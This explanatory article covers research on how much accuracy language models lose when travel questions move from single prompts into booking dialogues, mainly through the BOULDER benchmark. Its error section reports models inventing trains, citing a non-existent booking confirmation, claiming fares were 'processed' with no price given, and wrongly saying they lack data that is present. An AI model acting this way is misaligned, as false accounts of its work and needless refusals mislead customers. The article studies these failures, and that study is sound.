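# Measuring how much accuracy language models lose between a single question and a multi-turn task-oriented dialogue

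## The same question asked alone and inside a dialogue

Most of the well-known test scores for large language models, which are programs that generate text, come from isolated questions. The model gets one complete problem in one message, and the tester checks the reply. Companies also use these models as booking or support assistants, which talk with customers to complete tasks such as reserving a table or buying a train ticket. Researchers call these conversations task-oriented dialogues. A model may answer a question correctly in a test but get it wrong when a customer asks it halfway through a booking. Several research groups have measured this loss of accuracy by scoring the same tasks in both settings.

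### One train question in two forms

A traveller wants to go from Leicester to Cambridge and arrive before sunset at 16:07. Trains reach Cambridge hourly from 12:54 to 17:54, with a few more later. The right answer is the 14:09 departure, which arrives at 15:54 and is the last to get in before sunset. Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026), in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, put this question to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, both alone and inside a dialogue.

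In the first form, the isolated baseline, the model received the question, the sunset time and the full list of trains in a single message. It marked each arrival time in turn as before or after 16:07, and answered 14:09.

The second form, the dialogue version, kept the same trains and sunset time but put the question into a conversation between a customer and a travel assistant. The model recommended the 11:09 as the only train to arrive before sunset, on the grounds that the next one got in at 13:54, "which is after sunset". It also offered to sell the customer a ticket.

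Much else changes in the dialogue version. It opens with a system prompt, a block of instructions that the developer places before the conversation. This one covers four kinds of request (restaurants, hotels, attractions and trains) and gives the date and time. Part of it is a role prompt, which tells the model who it is and how to speak. Here the model is a helpful assistant for visitors to Cambridge and should stay friendly and polite throughout.

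The assistant also has tools, which are functions the model can request. For each one the developer supplies a tool schema, a machine-readable description of what the function does and which values it needs. The travel assistant has seven tools, and the schema for the train search has fields for the two stations, the weekday, and the earliest and latest times of departure and arrival. To search for a train, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the function and fills in the fields. According to OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, the application runs the function and then sends the tool definition, the original prompt, the tool call and its output back to the model, which writes a reply in ordinary language.

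A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply. After an opening greeting, the train conversation has two turns. In the first, the customer asks for trains between two stations after a certain time. The assistant calls the search tool and asks whether the customer has further preferences. In the second, the customer asks for the last departure that arrives before sunset, and the tested model writes the answer.

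By then the model has a long context. Context length is the amount of text given to the model, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). According to Anthropic's developer documentation, this includes the system prompt, every message, the tool results and the tool definitions, and each turn adds to the total. So the sunset question follows instructions for booking hotels and a schema for reserving restaurant tables, both irrelevant to it.

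### The gap

An item is one question with its data and its correct answer. If item *i* scores $a_i$ in the isolated baseline and $d_i$ in the dialogue version, then over *n* items

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - d_i)$$

where both scores come from the same model. On 100 sunset questions Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 alone and 0.64 in the dialogue, a gap of 0.34, or 34 points on a scale of 100. The gap can also be negative. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.95 alone and 0.98 in the dialogue on the same type of question.

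When answers are scored as right or wrong, each item adds 1, 0 or −1 to the sum, so the gap is a net figure. This hardly matters with a baseline of 0.98, because there are almost no wrong answers that could become right in the dialogue. With a baseline of 0.60, a gap of 10 points might mean that 10 answers in every 100 were lost, or that 30 were lost and 20 gained, which would be quite different findings.

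The formula only makes sense if the items are the same in both settings. If a model scores 90 on a set of isolated questions and 60 on a different set of conversations, the conversations may simply contain harder questions. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) criticizes much earlier work for using different subtasks in the conversations than in the single-turn tests, which ruled out a direct comparison. A paired comparison avoids this problem by testing every item in both settings, so that only the setting differs. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) goes further, turning each of 414 source tasks into four conversations and four matching single-turn controls, for 3,312 test cases per model.

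A dialogue score can mislead without a single-question baseline. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) took single instructions from an existing test and made each one the last message of a longer conversation. A judge model then compared the tested model's reply with a strong reference reply to the lone instruction. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B won 18.7 per cent of these comparisons, up from 16.3 per cent when it was given the instructions alone. OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat won 83.5 per cent, down from 88.5. By this measure, only GPT-5 Chat did worse in conversation, although its dialogue score was much higher than Llama's.

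In a second test, the judge compared each model's reply in the conversation with the same model's reply to the lone instruction. If a model did equally well in both settings, its conversational replies should win about half the time. For both models, they won 40.2 per cent. Llama's replies therefore did get worse in conversation, but they were already losing so often to the reference replies that the first measure could barely show the decline.

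### Points and per cent

The same loss can look small or large depending on whether it is reported as an absolute drop, which is the gap in percentage points, or a relative drop, which is that gap divided by the score on the question asked alone. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested DeepSeek V3.2 on several kinds of task, both alone and in conversations where the user's request changes along the way. Its accuracy fell from 76 to 53 per cent on writing database queries and from 36 to 15 per cent on hard web-search questions. The absolute drops are nearly equal, at 23 and 21 points, but the relative drops are 30 and 58 per cent.

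For a company deciding whether to put an assistant in front of customers, points are probably the more useful unit, since they show how many more people in every hundred will get a wrong answer. A relative drop shows what share of its single-question accuracy a model loses in dialogue. But a model that starts at 36 cannot lose more than 36 points, and *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), a study of the same kind of loss, warns that absolute gaps may depend partly on starting performance. Relative drops, however, are unstable when the starting score is low. Mistral Large 3 fell from 17 to 5 on the web-search questions, a drop of 71 per cent but only 12 questions out of 100.

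A single paper can report the loss in both percentage points and per cent. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, a preprint by Laban and Hayashi (2025), reports a fall from 90 to 65, which is 25 points or 28 per cent, and also an average drop of 39 per cent. The larger figure averages the percentage drops calculated for each task, which gives full weight to tasks on which models start low. In the preprint's results table, for example, GPT-4.1's score for writing summaries falls from 26.5 to 13.3, a loss of 13 points and half its original score.

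### Three ways to build the dialogue version

The train conversation has a fixed history, and the tested model writes only the last reply. Kartáč and colleagues wrote a template for each type of question, had a language model paraphrase it ten times, checked the paraphrases by hand, and filled in stations, times and search results from a database. Every model therefore receives the same text, and the train list is identical to the one in the isolated baseline.

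The drawback of a fixed history is that the model has to continue a conversation it did not write, so the test can't show whether it would have run the right search in the first place. The earlier replies may also influence the last one. A series of short, chatty messages could well lead the model to write another, and a fixed history makes that influence part of the test. Graf and colleagues also fixed the earlier turns, first using ones written by a strong model and then ones written by a weaker model. The scores changed, but the ranking of the models mostly stayed the same.

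A second method splits one request over several turns. The train question might become "I need to get to Cambridge today", then "I'm coming from Leicester", then "I'd like to be there before sunset". Laban and colleagues built their test this way. By the last turn, the user has supplied everything in the single-question baseline, so both versions contain the same information. Experimenters can also join the pieces back into one message to check that the splitting and rewording alone did not lower accuracy.

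The experimenter gives up control over the assistant's side of the conversation. The model replies after every piece, and a bad early guess stays in the context for the rest of the conversation. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* points out that models in this setting have to build repeatedly on their own replies. By the third turn, two models will be in different conversations, and the same model may be in different conversations on two runs. The early turns also lack information needed for a correct answer, so the score depends on how a model handles both incomplete requests and longer conversations.

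In the third method, a simulated user, usually another language model, plays the customer live while the tested model produces every reply. The experimenter fixes only the customer's goal and the scoring rule. This method comes closest to a real booking, but it adds a second source of variation because the simulated user chooses its own wording and can make mistakes. Laban and colleagues used a simulated user to decide which piece of a split request to reveal next, so the second and third methods overlap in practice. They reviewed several hundred of their conversations by hand and found errors by the simulator or the scoring components in fewer than 5 per cent. The errors put the tested model at a disadvantage in fewer than 2 per cent. They use the setup to study how models behave and don't claim that it shows how people behave.

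Researchers can also script the user's side of the dialogue. Tack and colleagues write the user's messages in advance so that the request that applies at the last turn is the original benchmark question, while the tested model generates its own replies throughout. This lets them control what the user says and still use the benchmark's answer key. A scripted user cannot react to what the assistant says, so for settings that need this, they offer a version in which a language model rephrases the script to fit the previous reply.

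### What changes together

Whichever method the experimenter picks, moving a question into a dialogue changes several things at the same moment. For the train question they are these:

| | Isolated baseline | Dialogue version |
|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | One | Two, after a greeting |
| Context length | The question and the train list | Also the system prompt, the tool schemas and the earlier messages |
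| Role | None | Friendly travel assistant |
| Tools | None | Seven |
| Position of the data | Directly after the question, in the same message | In an earlier tool result, with the question at the very end |
| Length of the reply | Long, usually with step-by-step working | Shorter on average |

The last row differs from the others because reply length is a result of the dialogue setting. Kartáč and colleagues found that models wrote less in the basic dialogue version, even though nobody had asked for short replies. Shorter replies may be part of how the other changes reduce accuracy, since a model that writes out every arrival time is less likely to overlook one.

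Researchers cannot tell from a 34-point gap which row is responsible, so they run ablations, in which they repeat the test with one feature of the setup removed or added and see how much the score moves. Kartáč and colleagues test the role this way, adding two sentences from the role prompt to the isolated baseline and leaving everything else as it was. Other features are harder to change alone. Removing the tools also removes the tool result that held the train list, so Kartáč and colleagues move the list into the system prompt, and the rerun changes the tools, the context length and the position of the data together.

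The effects of separate features also don't have to add up to the gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 95 in isolation, 93 with only a role prompt, 90 with only tools, and 70 with both. Adding the role to the baseline lowers the score by 2 points and adding the tools lowers it by 5, for a total of 7 points out of a 25-point gap. Removing the role from the full dialogue raises the score by 20 points and removing the tools raises it by 23, for a total of 43. Both sets of ablations are correct, but most of the loss occurs only when the two features are combined, and an experimenter who ran only one set would miss this.

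## BOULDER: travel questions asked alone and in a booking dialogue

The sunset question comes from BOULDER, a benchmark that Kartáč and colleagues published in July 2026 in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting. It covers eight travel tasks with 100 questions each. Every question is asked both alone and in a dialogue, with the same data and correct answer. All eight models in the detailed results scored lower in dialogue on average, by 17 to 51 points. But the loss varies so much between tasks that a model's average loss depends heavily on which tasks the benchmark includes.

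### The eight tasks

The questions concern restaurants, hotels, attractions and trains in and around Cambridge.

| Task | What the customer wants to know | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket price | The total fare for a group with different classes and discounts | Exact match, to the nearest pound |
| Hotel price | The total cost for a group, some of whom may arrive or leave on a different day | Exact match |
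| Departure time | The last train that arrives before sunset | Exact match |
| Departure frequency | The average interval between trains in one part of the day | Normalized error |
| Opening hours | Which restaurants are open during a given period | Precision |
| Distance | How far the hotel is from a restaurant | Normalized error |
| Direction | Whether an attraction lies, say, north of a restaurant | Exact match |
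| Walking route | The shortest order in which to visit two to four attractions | Exact match |

Some tasks mix arithmetic with everyday knowledge. In one hotel question, six people want two nights at the Limehouse. Two take single rooms at £40 a night and four share two double rooms at £75 a night, but one of the four arrives a day late. The late arrival doesn't change the bill because the hotel charges by the room, so the total is £460, with £160 for the singles and £300 for the doubles. If a guest in a single room had arrived a day late instead, the bill would have been £40 lower.

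Other tasks start with a long list of search results. One customer asks how often trains run from Broxbourne to Cambridge between 20:00 and midnight on a Thursday. The search returns 59 trains, of which 12 leave in that period, the first at 20:07 and the last at 23:37. That makes 11 intervals over 210 minutes, or one train every 19 minutes on average.

A program generates each question by choosing values at random within set limits. For a ticket question, it picks two to six passengers, then decides whether each one travels first class, needs a return ticket and holds a discount card. Researchers can therefore produce new questions at any time, which reduces the risk of data contamination, where a model does well because its training text contained the test.

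The underlying data come from *MultiWOZ* (2018), a collection of written booking conversations for testing whether a system keeps track of a customer's wishes and writes suitable replies. According to *Are LLMs All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?* (2023), it has over 10,000 dialogues in seven domains and includes database files that let researchers simulate a full interaction. Kartáč and colleagues used only the database files and wrote their own conversations.

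BOULDER also changes the data. The original trains ran at very regular intervals, which would have made the frequency questions too easy, so BOULDER simulates two operators on the same route and varies the service by time of day. It gives each restaurant random opening hours and converts map positions into metres from the south-west corner of the map, so that a model can work out distances with Pythagoras' theorem.

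### Three settings

Every task has the same two forms as the sunset question, and the length of the fixed history in the dialogue version depends on the task. The train conversations are short, but in a walking-route conversation the customer asks for a hotel, the assistant finds and books one, and the customer then asks about two to four attractions one at a time before asking for the shortest route. By then, the hotel's location is several messages back, and each attraction's location is in a separate tool result.

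Four of the assistant's seven tools search for restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions. The other three reserve a table, book a hotel and buy train tickets, although in the test they cannot change the database. None of the seven returns the answer to a test question. A model could repeat the train search with the sunset time as the latest arrival, which would shorten the list, but it would still have to pick out the last train. It also has no calculator for distances and fares.

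The third setting, the concise dialogue, adds two instructions to the end of the system prompt, which tell the model to keep its replies concise and conversational and to use at most two short sentences in each. Short replies matter most for assistants that speak, since few customers want to listen to long calculations. The limit is severe for the models tested here because it also restricts their reasoning, all of which happens in the reply.

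The two main settings share data but are not perfectly matched. In the hotel and frequency examples that Kartáč and colleagues print, the baseline tells the model to "calculate" the answer, while the customer in the dialogue asks how often the trains run. A model that replies "roughly every two hours" has ignored the data, but a person at an information desk might answer the same way. Some of the accuracy gap may therefore come from the wording of the question.

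Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the tested models, also wrote the ten paraphrases of each conversation template, so when it is tested, it continues a conversation largely in its own words. Whether this helps it is unknown, but Graf and colleagues' test in which a second author wrote the earlier turns suggests that the effect is modest.

### From a reply to a score

The replies are free text, so Kartáč and colleagues used a language model to extract the answer from each one. The extractor has a separate prompt for each kind of answer, such as a price, a time or a list of restaurants. It returns the answer in a fixed format, or an empty value if the reply doesn't contain an answer. If the reply gives a range, such as 20 to 30 minutes, the extractor returns the midpoint.

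For five of the tasks, the extracted answer is scored as either right or wrong. In the Limehouse question, £459 scores 0, the same as £900. In the sunset question, a train that leaves too early scores 0, the same as one that arrives after dark, although the first only shortens the traveller's time in Cambridge and the second gets them there too late.

Opening-hours questions have several correct answers, so they are scored by precision, the share of restaurants listed in the reply that are correct. Precision does not penalize omissions. In one dialogue, a customer asked for Chinese restaurants open from 12:45 to 17:15, and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly listed two. It then rejected a third because it was open "only" from 09:30 to 22:30, although those hours cover the whole period. The reply still has a precision of 1. Ignoring omissions probably helps explain why opening hours show the smallest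 average gap of the eight tasks.

Distances and frequencies use a normalized error, which converts the size of a mistake into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + E/k}$$

Here *E* is the difference between the model's answer and the correct one, and *k* is 500 metres for distances and 5 minutes for frequencies. Kartáč and colleagues describe *k* as a marginally acceptable error, and an error of that size scores 0.5. In the isolated baseline, Cohere's Command A answered 20 minutes instead of 19 on the Broxbourne question, which scores 0.83. If the reply contains no answer, *E* is infinite and the score is 0.

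This makes distance scores harder to interpret than the others. A model that averages 0.40 may have given the exact distance in 40 replies out of 100 and no distance in the other 60, or it may have been 750 metres out every time. The choice of *k* affects the size of the gap, but the overall difference between baseline and dialogue stayed statistically significant even when Kartáč and colleagues made *k* orders of magnitude larger.

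Models can also score points on some tasks by guessing. A walking route has two possible orders with two attractions, six with three, and 24 with four. If the three lengths are equally common, a model that picks an order at random is right about 24 per cent of the time. In dialogue, Qwen3 4B and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.24 on this task and Mistral Small scored 0.25, so these models may have done no better than chance. Mistral Small scored 0.48 on the direction questions, where it answered yes almost regardless of the data.

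### Correcting for the extractor's mistakes

Kartáč and colleagues checked the extractor by hand on 5,760 replies, 30 for each combination of eight models, eight tasks and three settings, and found it accurate 95 to 99 per cent of the time. On 160 replies that two people annotated, the annotators' corrected answers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

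Even if the extractor's error rate is only a few per cent, it could still distort the gap if it differs between the settings. A baseline reply often ends with a line marked as the final answer, while a dialogue reply may mention the price in passing and then offer a booking. An extractor that missed more answers in dialogue replies would create a gap in measured accuracy even if the model answered correctly in both settings.

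To remove this bias they used prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, designed for cases where a researcher has many cheap machine predictions and a few reliable measurements. In BOULDER, the predictions are scores based on the extractor's output and the measurements are scores based on a person's reading of the same replies. The corrected average is

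$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{A} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}(A_j - H_j)$$

where $\bar{A}$ is the average automatic score over all *N* replies, *M* is the number of replies checked by hand, and $A_j$ and $H_j$ are the automatic score and the person's score for checked reply *j*. The first term is the ordinary average. The second is the extractor's average error on the checked replies, which the formula subtracts.

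Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of a model's 100 replies are scored as right using the extractor's answers. In a sample of 30 checked replies, the extractor's answers give 25 right and a person counts 26, because the extractor missed one oddly phrased answer. The extractor's average error is −1/30, so the corrected score is 0.80 + 0.03 = 0.83.

The method also gives a confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true value in 95 per cent of cases:

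$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s^2_{A-H}}{M} + \frac{s^2_A}{N}}$$

The two variances, written $s^2$, measure how much the extractor's errors and the automatic scores vary from reply to reply. In the invented example, the interval is about ±0.10. The 30 hand-checked replies alone would give 0.87 with an interval of about ±0.12, so adding the automatic scores makes the estimate somewhat more precise. With intervals this wide, 100 questions per task are too few to settle small differences on a single task.

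In its basic form, the method assumes that the checked and unchecked replies come from the same source, so Kartáč and colleagues calculated a separate correction for every combination of task, model and setting. Sharing one correction would have required much less annotation, but it can produce misleading comparisons. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well an automatic grader separated right from wrong answers, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). On biology exam questions, the grader Mistral Large scored 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on another's. When Fiedler used one correction for two models, the estimate could identify the wrong model as better with high confidence. The same could happen when comparing two settings, although BOULDER's extractor is far more accurate than that grader.

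Checking only 30 replies is a weakness. If the extractor makes no mistakes in those 30, the correction is zero and the interval doesn't allow for extraction error. But an extractor that is wrong 10 per cent of the time would still make no mistakes in 30 replies about once in 24 tries. *PPI++* (2023), a later refinement of the method, adds a weight that shifts the estimate between using the hand-checked replies alone and using the full combination, depending on how useful the predictions are. With an extractor this accurate, the two versions should give similar results.

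### Results for eight models

The models range from Qwen3 4B, which has 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), to DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion. Averaging the per-task scores gives the following figures, with the gaps calculated before rounding:

| Model | Isolated baseline | Dialogue version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
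| Qwen3 30B | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Command A 111B | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 671B | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.17 |

Kartáč and colleagues report that most baselines are between 0.87 and 0.97, while Gemini's is only slightly above 0.70. The averages of their per-task scores differ slightly from these figures, most noticeably for Gemini. The abstract in the conference proceedings gives the number of models as nine, but the detailed results include eight.

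The models score similarly on isolated questions. Qwen3 4B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop, scores within 6 points of Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the question comes alone, but 41 points behind it in dialogue. Someone choosing between the two for a booking assistant based only on the isolated questions would miss most of the difference.

Larger models tend to do better in dialogue, but not always. Among the three Qwen models, the gap between single-question and dialogue accuracy shrinks from 51 to 42 to 27 points as model size increases. Command A, however, has more than 25 times as many parameters as the smallest Qwen model and is no more accurate in dialogue.

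Scores in the ordinary dialogue were often only slightly higher than in the concise dialogue, which limited replies to two sentences. Replies in the ordinary dialogue were already short, so there was less to cut.

### What goes into an average gap

The averages for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 4B cover very different patterns:

| Task | Claude alone | Claude in dialogue | Gap | Qwen3 4B alone | Qwen3 4B in dialogue | Gap |
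|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket price | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Hotel price | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Departure time | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| Departure frequency | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Opening hours | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Distance | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Direction | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
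| Walking route | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

Claude lost an average of 17 points in dialogue across the eight tasks. Distance (60 points) and departure time (34 points) account for about 70 per cent of the total loss. Only the walking-route questions show a loss close to the average, and Claude lost 7 points or fewer on each of the other five tasks.

Qwen3 4B lost at least 37 points on six of the eight tasks and came close to its baseline only on opening hours. Distance and departure time account for about 42 per cent of its total loss. The average is a fair summary here because the model does badly in dialogue on nearly every task.

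An average gap is a weighted sum. If task *t* has a gap $g_t$ and makes up a share $w_t$ of the questions, then

$$\text{gap} = \sum_t w_t\, g_t$$

Each of BOULDER's eight tasks has 100 questions, so each makes up one eighth of the total. That is sensible for a benchmark, but customers don't ask questions in those proportions. If only one question in 50 were about distance and the rest were spread evenly over the other seven tasks, Claude's gap would fall from 17 points to 11, and Qwen3 4B's from 51 to 46. An operator could also give the assistant a tool that measures distances, which might remove the largest single loss.

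Every model lost at least 60 points on distance, and this was the largest loss of any task for six of the eight. Qwen3 30B lost one point more on ticket prices, and Qwen3 235B lost three points more on walking routes. Command A fell from 1.00 on single questions to 0 in dialogue, and DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 1.00 to 0.04. Rounding cannot explain losses this large, since a reply rounded to the nearest hundred metres is at most 50 metres out and scores at least 0.91. In the spatial tasks, the models mostly refused to do the calculation or relied on shortcuts such as the name of the district. Without the distance questions, the average gap over all eight models would fall from 36 points to 30, so the main finding doesn't depend on them, although they account for much of Claude's gap.

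### When the baseline goes wrong

Gemini 2.5 Flash has the second-smallest gap, partly because it did badly on the isolated questions. Kartáč and colleagues report that in this baseline it often wrote Python code when the prompt asked it to solve the problem directly. Nobody ran the code, so the extractor had no answer to find, even if the program would have calculated the fare correctly.

The problem probably mostly affects the two tasks where Gemini's baseline is lowest, both of which lend themselves to a short program. On ticket prices it scored 0.33 alone and 0.32 in dialogue, an apparent gap of one point. But Gemini can do these sums, since it scored 0.97 when Kartáč and colleagues reran the dialogue with the customer's requests merged into one message and no tools. If its ticket-price baseline had been 0.97, the gap on that task would have been 65 points, and its average gap over the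 eight tasks would have been 30 points instead of 22.

On departure frequency, Gemini scored 0.63 alone and 0.81 in dialogue, a gap of −18 points. It probably did better in dialogue because that version stopped it from writing code, not because conversation helped it count trains. A gap is reliable only if both scores are, and a low baseline may reflect a format problem rather than the difficulty of the question.

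### Limits of the benchmark

All the questions are about travel in and around one English city. Kartáč and colleagues note that four travel domains may not represent harder applications such as medical advice. In every task, the data are also complete, the answer is definite, and the customer never changes their mind.

A more serious limit is that no model ran with a separate reasoning trace, the hidden working that some models write before they reply. With a trace, a model could work through 59 trains and then answer in one friendly sentence, so the short replies of a dialogue would reduce its accuracy much less. Kartáč and colleagues agree that this is the obvious remedy but consider it too slow and expensive for customer service, though speed and cost change quickly. The results describe models that do their working in the reply, and they may overstate the loss for models that reason in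 a separate trace.

Most of the open models were also quantized, with their parameters stored at lower precision to save memory. Command A and Qwen3 235B ran at about 4 bits per parameter, which may well have lowered their scores. The gap compares each model with itself, so a loss of quality that was equal in both settings would largely cancel out. Quantization could still affect the gap if it did more harm in long conversations than in single messages, which BOULDER does not test. The gap also appears in models that were not quantized.

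All the models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. This makes the results easy to reproduce but gives only one reply to each question. Many deployed assistants choose among likely tokens with some randomness, so a customer could get the right train on one attempt and the wrong one on the next. BOULDER's scores don't measure how often that would happen.

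## Errors that appear only in the dialogue version

Kartáč and colleagues read replies to questions that a model had answered correctly in the isolated baseline but incorrectly in the dialogue. They describe eight overlapping kinds of error, several of which can occur in a single hotel bill.

### A hotel bill, line by line

Qwen3 30B gave the right total of £460 for the Limehouse question, with its six guests and one late arrival, when the question came alone. In the dialogue it opened its reply with a total of £330 and then itemized the bill:

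| | Isolated baseline | Dialogue version |
|---|---|---|
| Two single rooms | £40 × 2 nights × 2 rooms = £160 | £40 × 2 = £80 |
| Two double rooms | £75 × 2 nights × 2 rooms = £300 | £75 × 2 = £150 |
| Late arrival | No change | An extra double room for one night, £75 |
| Sum of the lines | £460 | £305 |
| Total given to the customer | £460 | £330 |

In the baseline, the model calculated the price of one room for two nights and then multiplied it by the number of rooms. In the dialogue, it did only one of these multiplications on each line of the bill, so it undercharged by £80 for the singles and £150 for the doubles.

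The missing reasoning is even clearer in the case of the late arrival. In the baseline, the model first wrote that this guest would be in the room for only one night, then noted that the hotel reserves the room for both nights and charged the full price. The dialogue reply omits this reasoning and puts the late guest in a third double room that nobody asked for.

After reaching £305, the model wrote that it would recalculate but did no further arithmetic. It referred to a "booking confirmation" for £330 and repeated its opening figure. No such confirmation existed, because the conversation contained a hotel search but no booking.

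Kartáč and colleagues call this pattern, in which the model gives its answer before the explanation, post-hoc rationalization. The order matters because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. In the baseline, £160 and £300 were already in the text when the model had to produce the total, whereas in the dialogue it had to produce the total before writing any of the multiplications.

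The pattern is common in DeepSeek V3.2, Command A, Qwen3 30B and Mistral Small. One of Command A's hotel bills opens with £780 and then lists rooms costing £240 and £600, which come to £840. Another opens with £1,024, lists £750, £365 and £73, and repeats £1,024 as their sum, which should be £1,188. The second error is probably worse for a customer, who would have to redo the addition to notice it.

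Some replies contradict themselves with no calculation between the conflicting statements. Qwen3 4B recommended a train as the last one to arrive before the 21:18 sunset, gave its arrival time as 23:07, wrote that this was after sunset, and offered to book the train. Qwen3 235B answered no when asked whether a park was west of a restaurant, then placed the park "slightly to the west".

### Refusals and rules of thumb

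Most of the models sometimes avoided the task, mainly when it needed a calculation. When asked how often trains run from Broxbourne to Cambridge, Command A replied that it did not have the information, although the list of 59 trains was in the conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that it could not calculate a distance. It also sometimes requested tools that did not exist, such as one for measuring the distance between two points.

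DeepSeek V3.2 more often asked for information it already had. When a customer wanted the shortest walking route from the hotel, it asked which hotel. Qwen3 30B told a customer that the cost of the tickets had been "successfully calculated and processed" but gave no price. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Mistral Small rarely avoided a task.

Models also used rules of thumb instead of calculating. Mistral Small gave the distance between a hotel and a restaurant as 1.5 miles, a 30-minute walk, when it was about 600 metres. Command A listed trains at 19:27, 20:57, 22:27 and 23:57, which are 90 minutes apart, but described them as running "roughly every two hours". Qwen3 4B answered that a museum was not south of a restaurant because both were in the east of the city. Mistral Small sometimes answered direction questions with only "Yes, it is."

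BOULDER scores a bad guess higher than a refusal. The 1.5-mile answer is off by about 1,800 metres and scores 0.22 under the normalized error, while a reply with no distance scores 0. Most customers would rather be told that the assistant cannot measure distances than leave half an hour early for a nearby restaurant.

### Invented data and misapplied rules

Some replies contain data that appear nowhere in the conversation. A customer asked Qwen3 30B how often trains ran on a Friday evening. The model answered every 30 minutes instead of every 60 and listed nine departures from 19:16 to 23:16, inventing every second one. On the same type of question, Qwen3 235B gave an interval of 20 to 30 minutes instead of 60 and invented one train.

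Claude Sonnet 4.5 told a customer that the restaurant La Mimosa was closed on Thursdays, although the search result listed it as open. It correctly recommended two other restaurants, so the reply would lose nothing under BOULDER's precision score. The examples therefore include errors that don't contribute to the measured accuracy gap.

In other replies, the model has the right data but applies a rule backwards. DeepSeek V3.2 took 60 per cent off a £28.70 ticket by multiplying by 0.6, which gives £17.22. It should have multiplied by 0.4, which gives £11.48. Qwen3 4B made a similar mistake with a guest who arrived a day before the others, who stayed four nights at a hotel. It charged for three nights on that guest's room instead of five.

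The map questions produced inversions too. In one printed example, the question is whether a gallery at [22100, 8790] is north of a restaurant at [22256, 10065]. The second number measures metres north of the map's southern edge, so the gallery is 1,275 metres further south and the answer is no. Qwen3 235B answered no in the baseline and yes in the dialogue. Kartáč and colleagues print "yes" as the correct answer but discuss the example as if it were no, which fits the coordinates. This is almost certainly a misprint rather than a fault in the answer key, because all eight models scored 0.99 or 1.00 on direction questions alone, which would be very unlikely if the key were often wrong.

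Models made mistakes with time limits. Most models that failed on the train task chose trains that were too late. For example, with sunset at 19:01, Qwen3 30B chose a train arriving at 19:35. Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead chose trains that were too early. With sunset at 17:48, it recommended a train arriving at 14:43, then mentioned that the next one got in at 16:43, "which is still before sunset". Gemini 2.5 Flash included a restaurant that closes at 18:00 in a list of places open until 18:15.

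Models also changed what the customer had asked for. One customer wanted a restaurant open for at least an hour between 06:30 and 09:00. Qwen3 235B offered one that opens at 09:00, on the grounds that it was open "for at least a moment" in that period. Qwen3 30B listed only moderately priced restaurants for a customer who had not mentioned price.

### Reply length

The hotel bill suggests how the short replies of the dialogue version, which nobody asked for, could cost accuracy.

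Evidence from outside travel booking suggests that extra context shortens a model's working. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave models the same mathematics and science problems alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, or after an unrelated problem in the same conversation. The added context shortened reasoning traces by up to 74 per cent. BOULDER's models ran without these traces, but replies without a trace also got shorter in Qwen3.5 27B, which can run either way. After the long passage, its traces fell from 8,003 to 3,762 tokens on average, and its replies without a trace fell from 1,664 to 1,348.

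Most of the missing text was the model checking its answer. When the problem followed the Shakespeare passage, Qwen3 32B's reasoning traces were 12 per cent shorter before the first candidate answer and 36 per cent shorter after it. Rodionov and colleagues then cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished traces and had the model continue. Given only the problem and the partial trace, the model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21 per cent of cases. When 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text came before the same problem and partial trace, it did so in 46 per cent.

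Shorter reasoning did not always lower accuracy by much, however. On a set of hard science questions, Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote 74 per cent less reasoning after an earlier problem, and its score fell from 89.6 to 88.7. The open model gpt-oss-120b wrote 66 per cent less after the long passage and fell from 78.3 to 57.6. Olmo 3 7B Instruct, which has no separate reasoning trace, wrote longer replies in both conditions and still lost about a point of accuracy.

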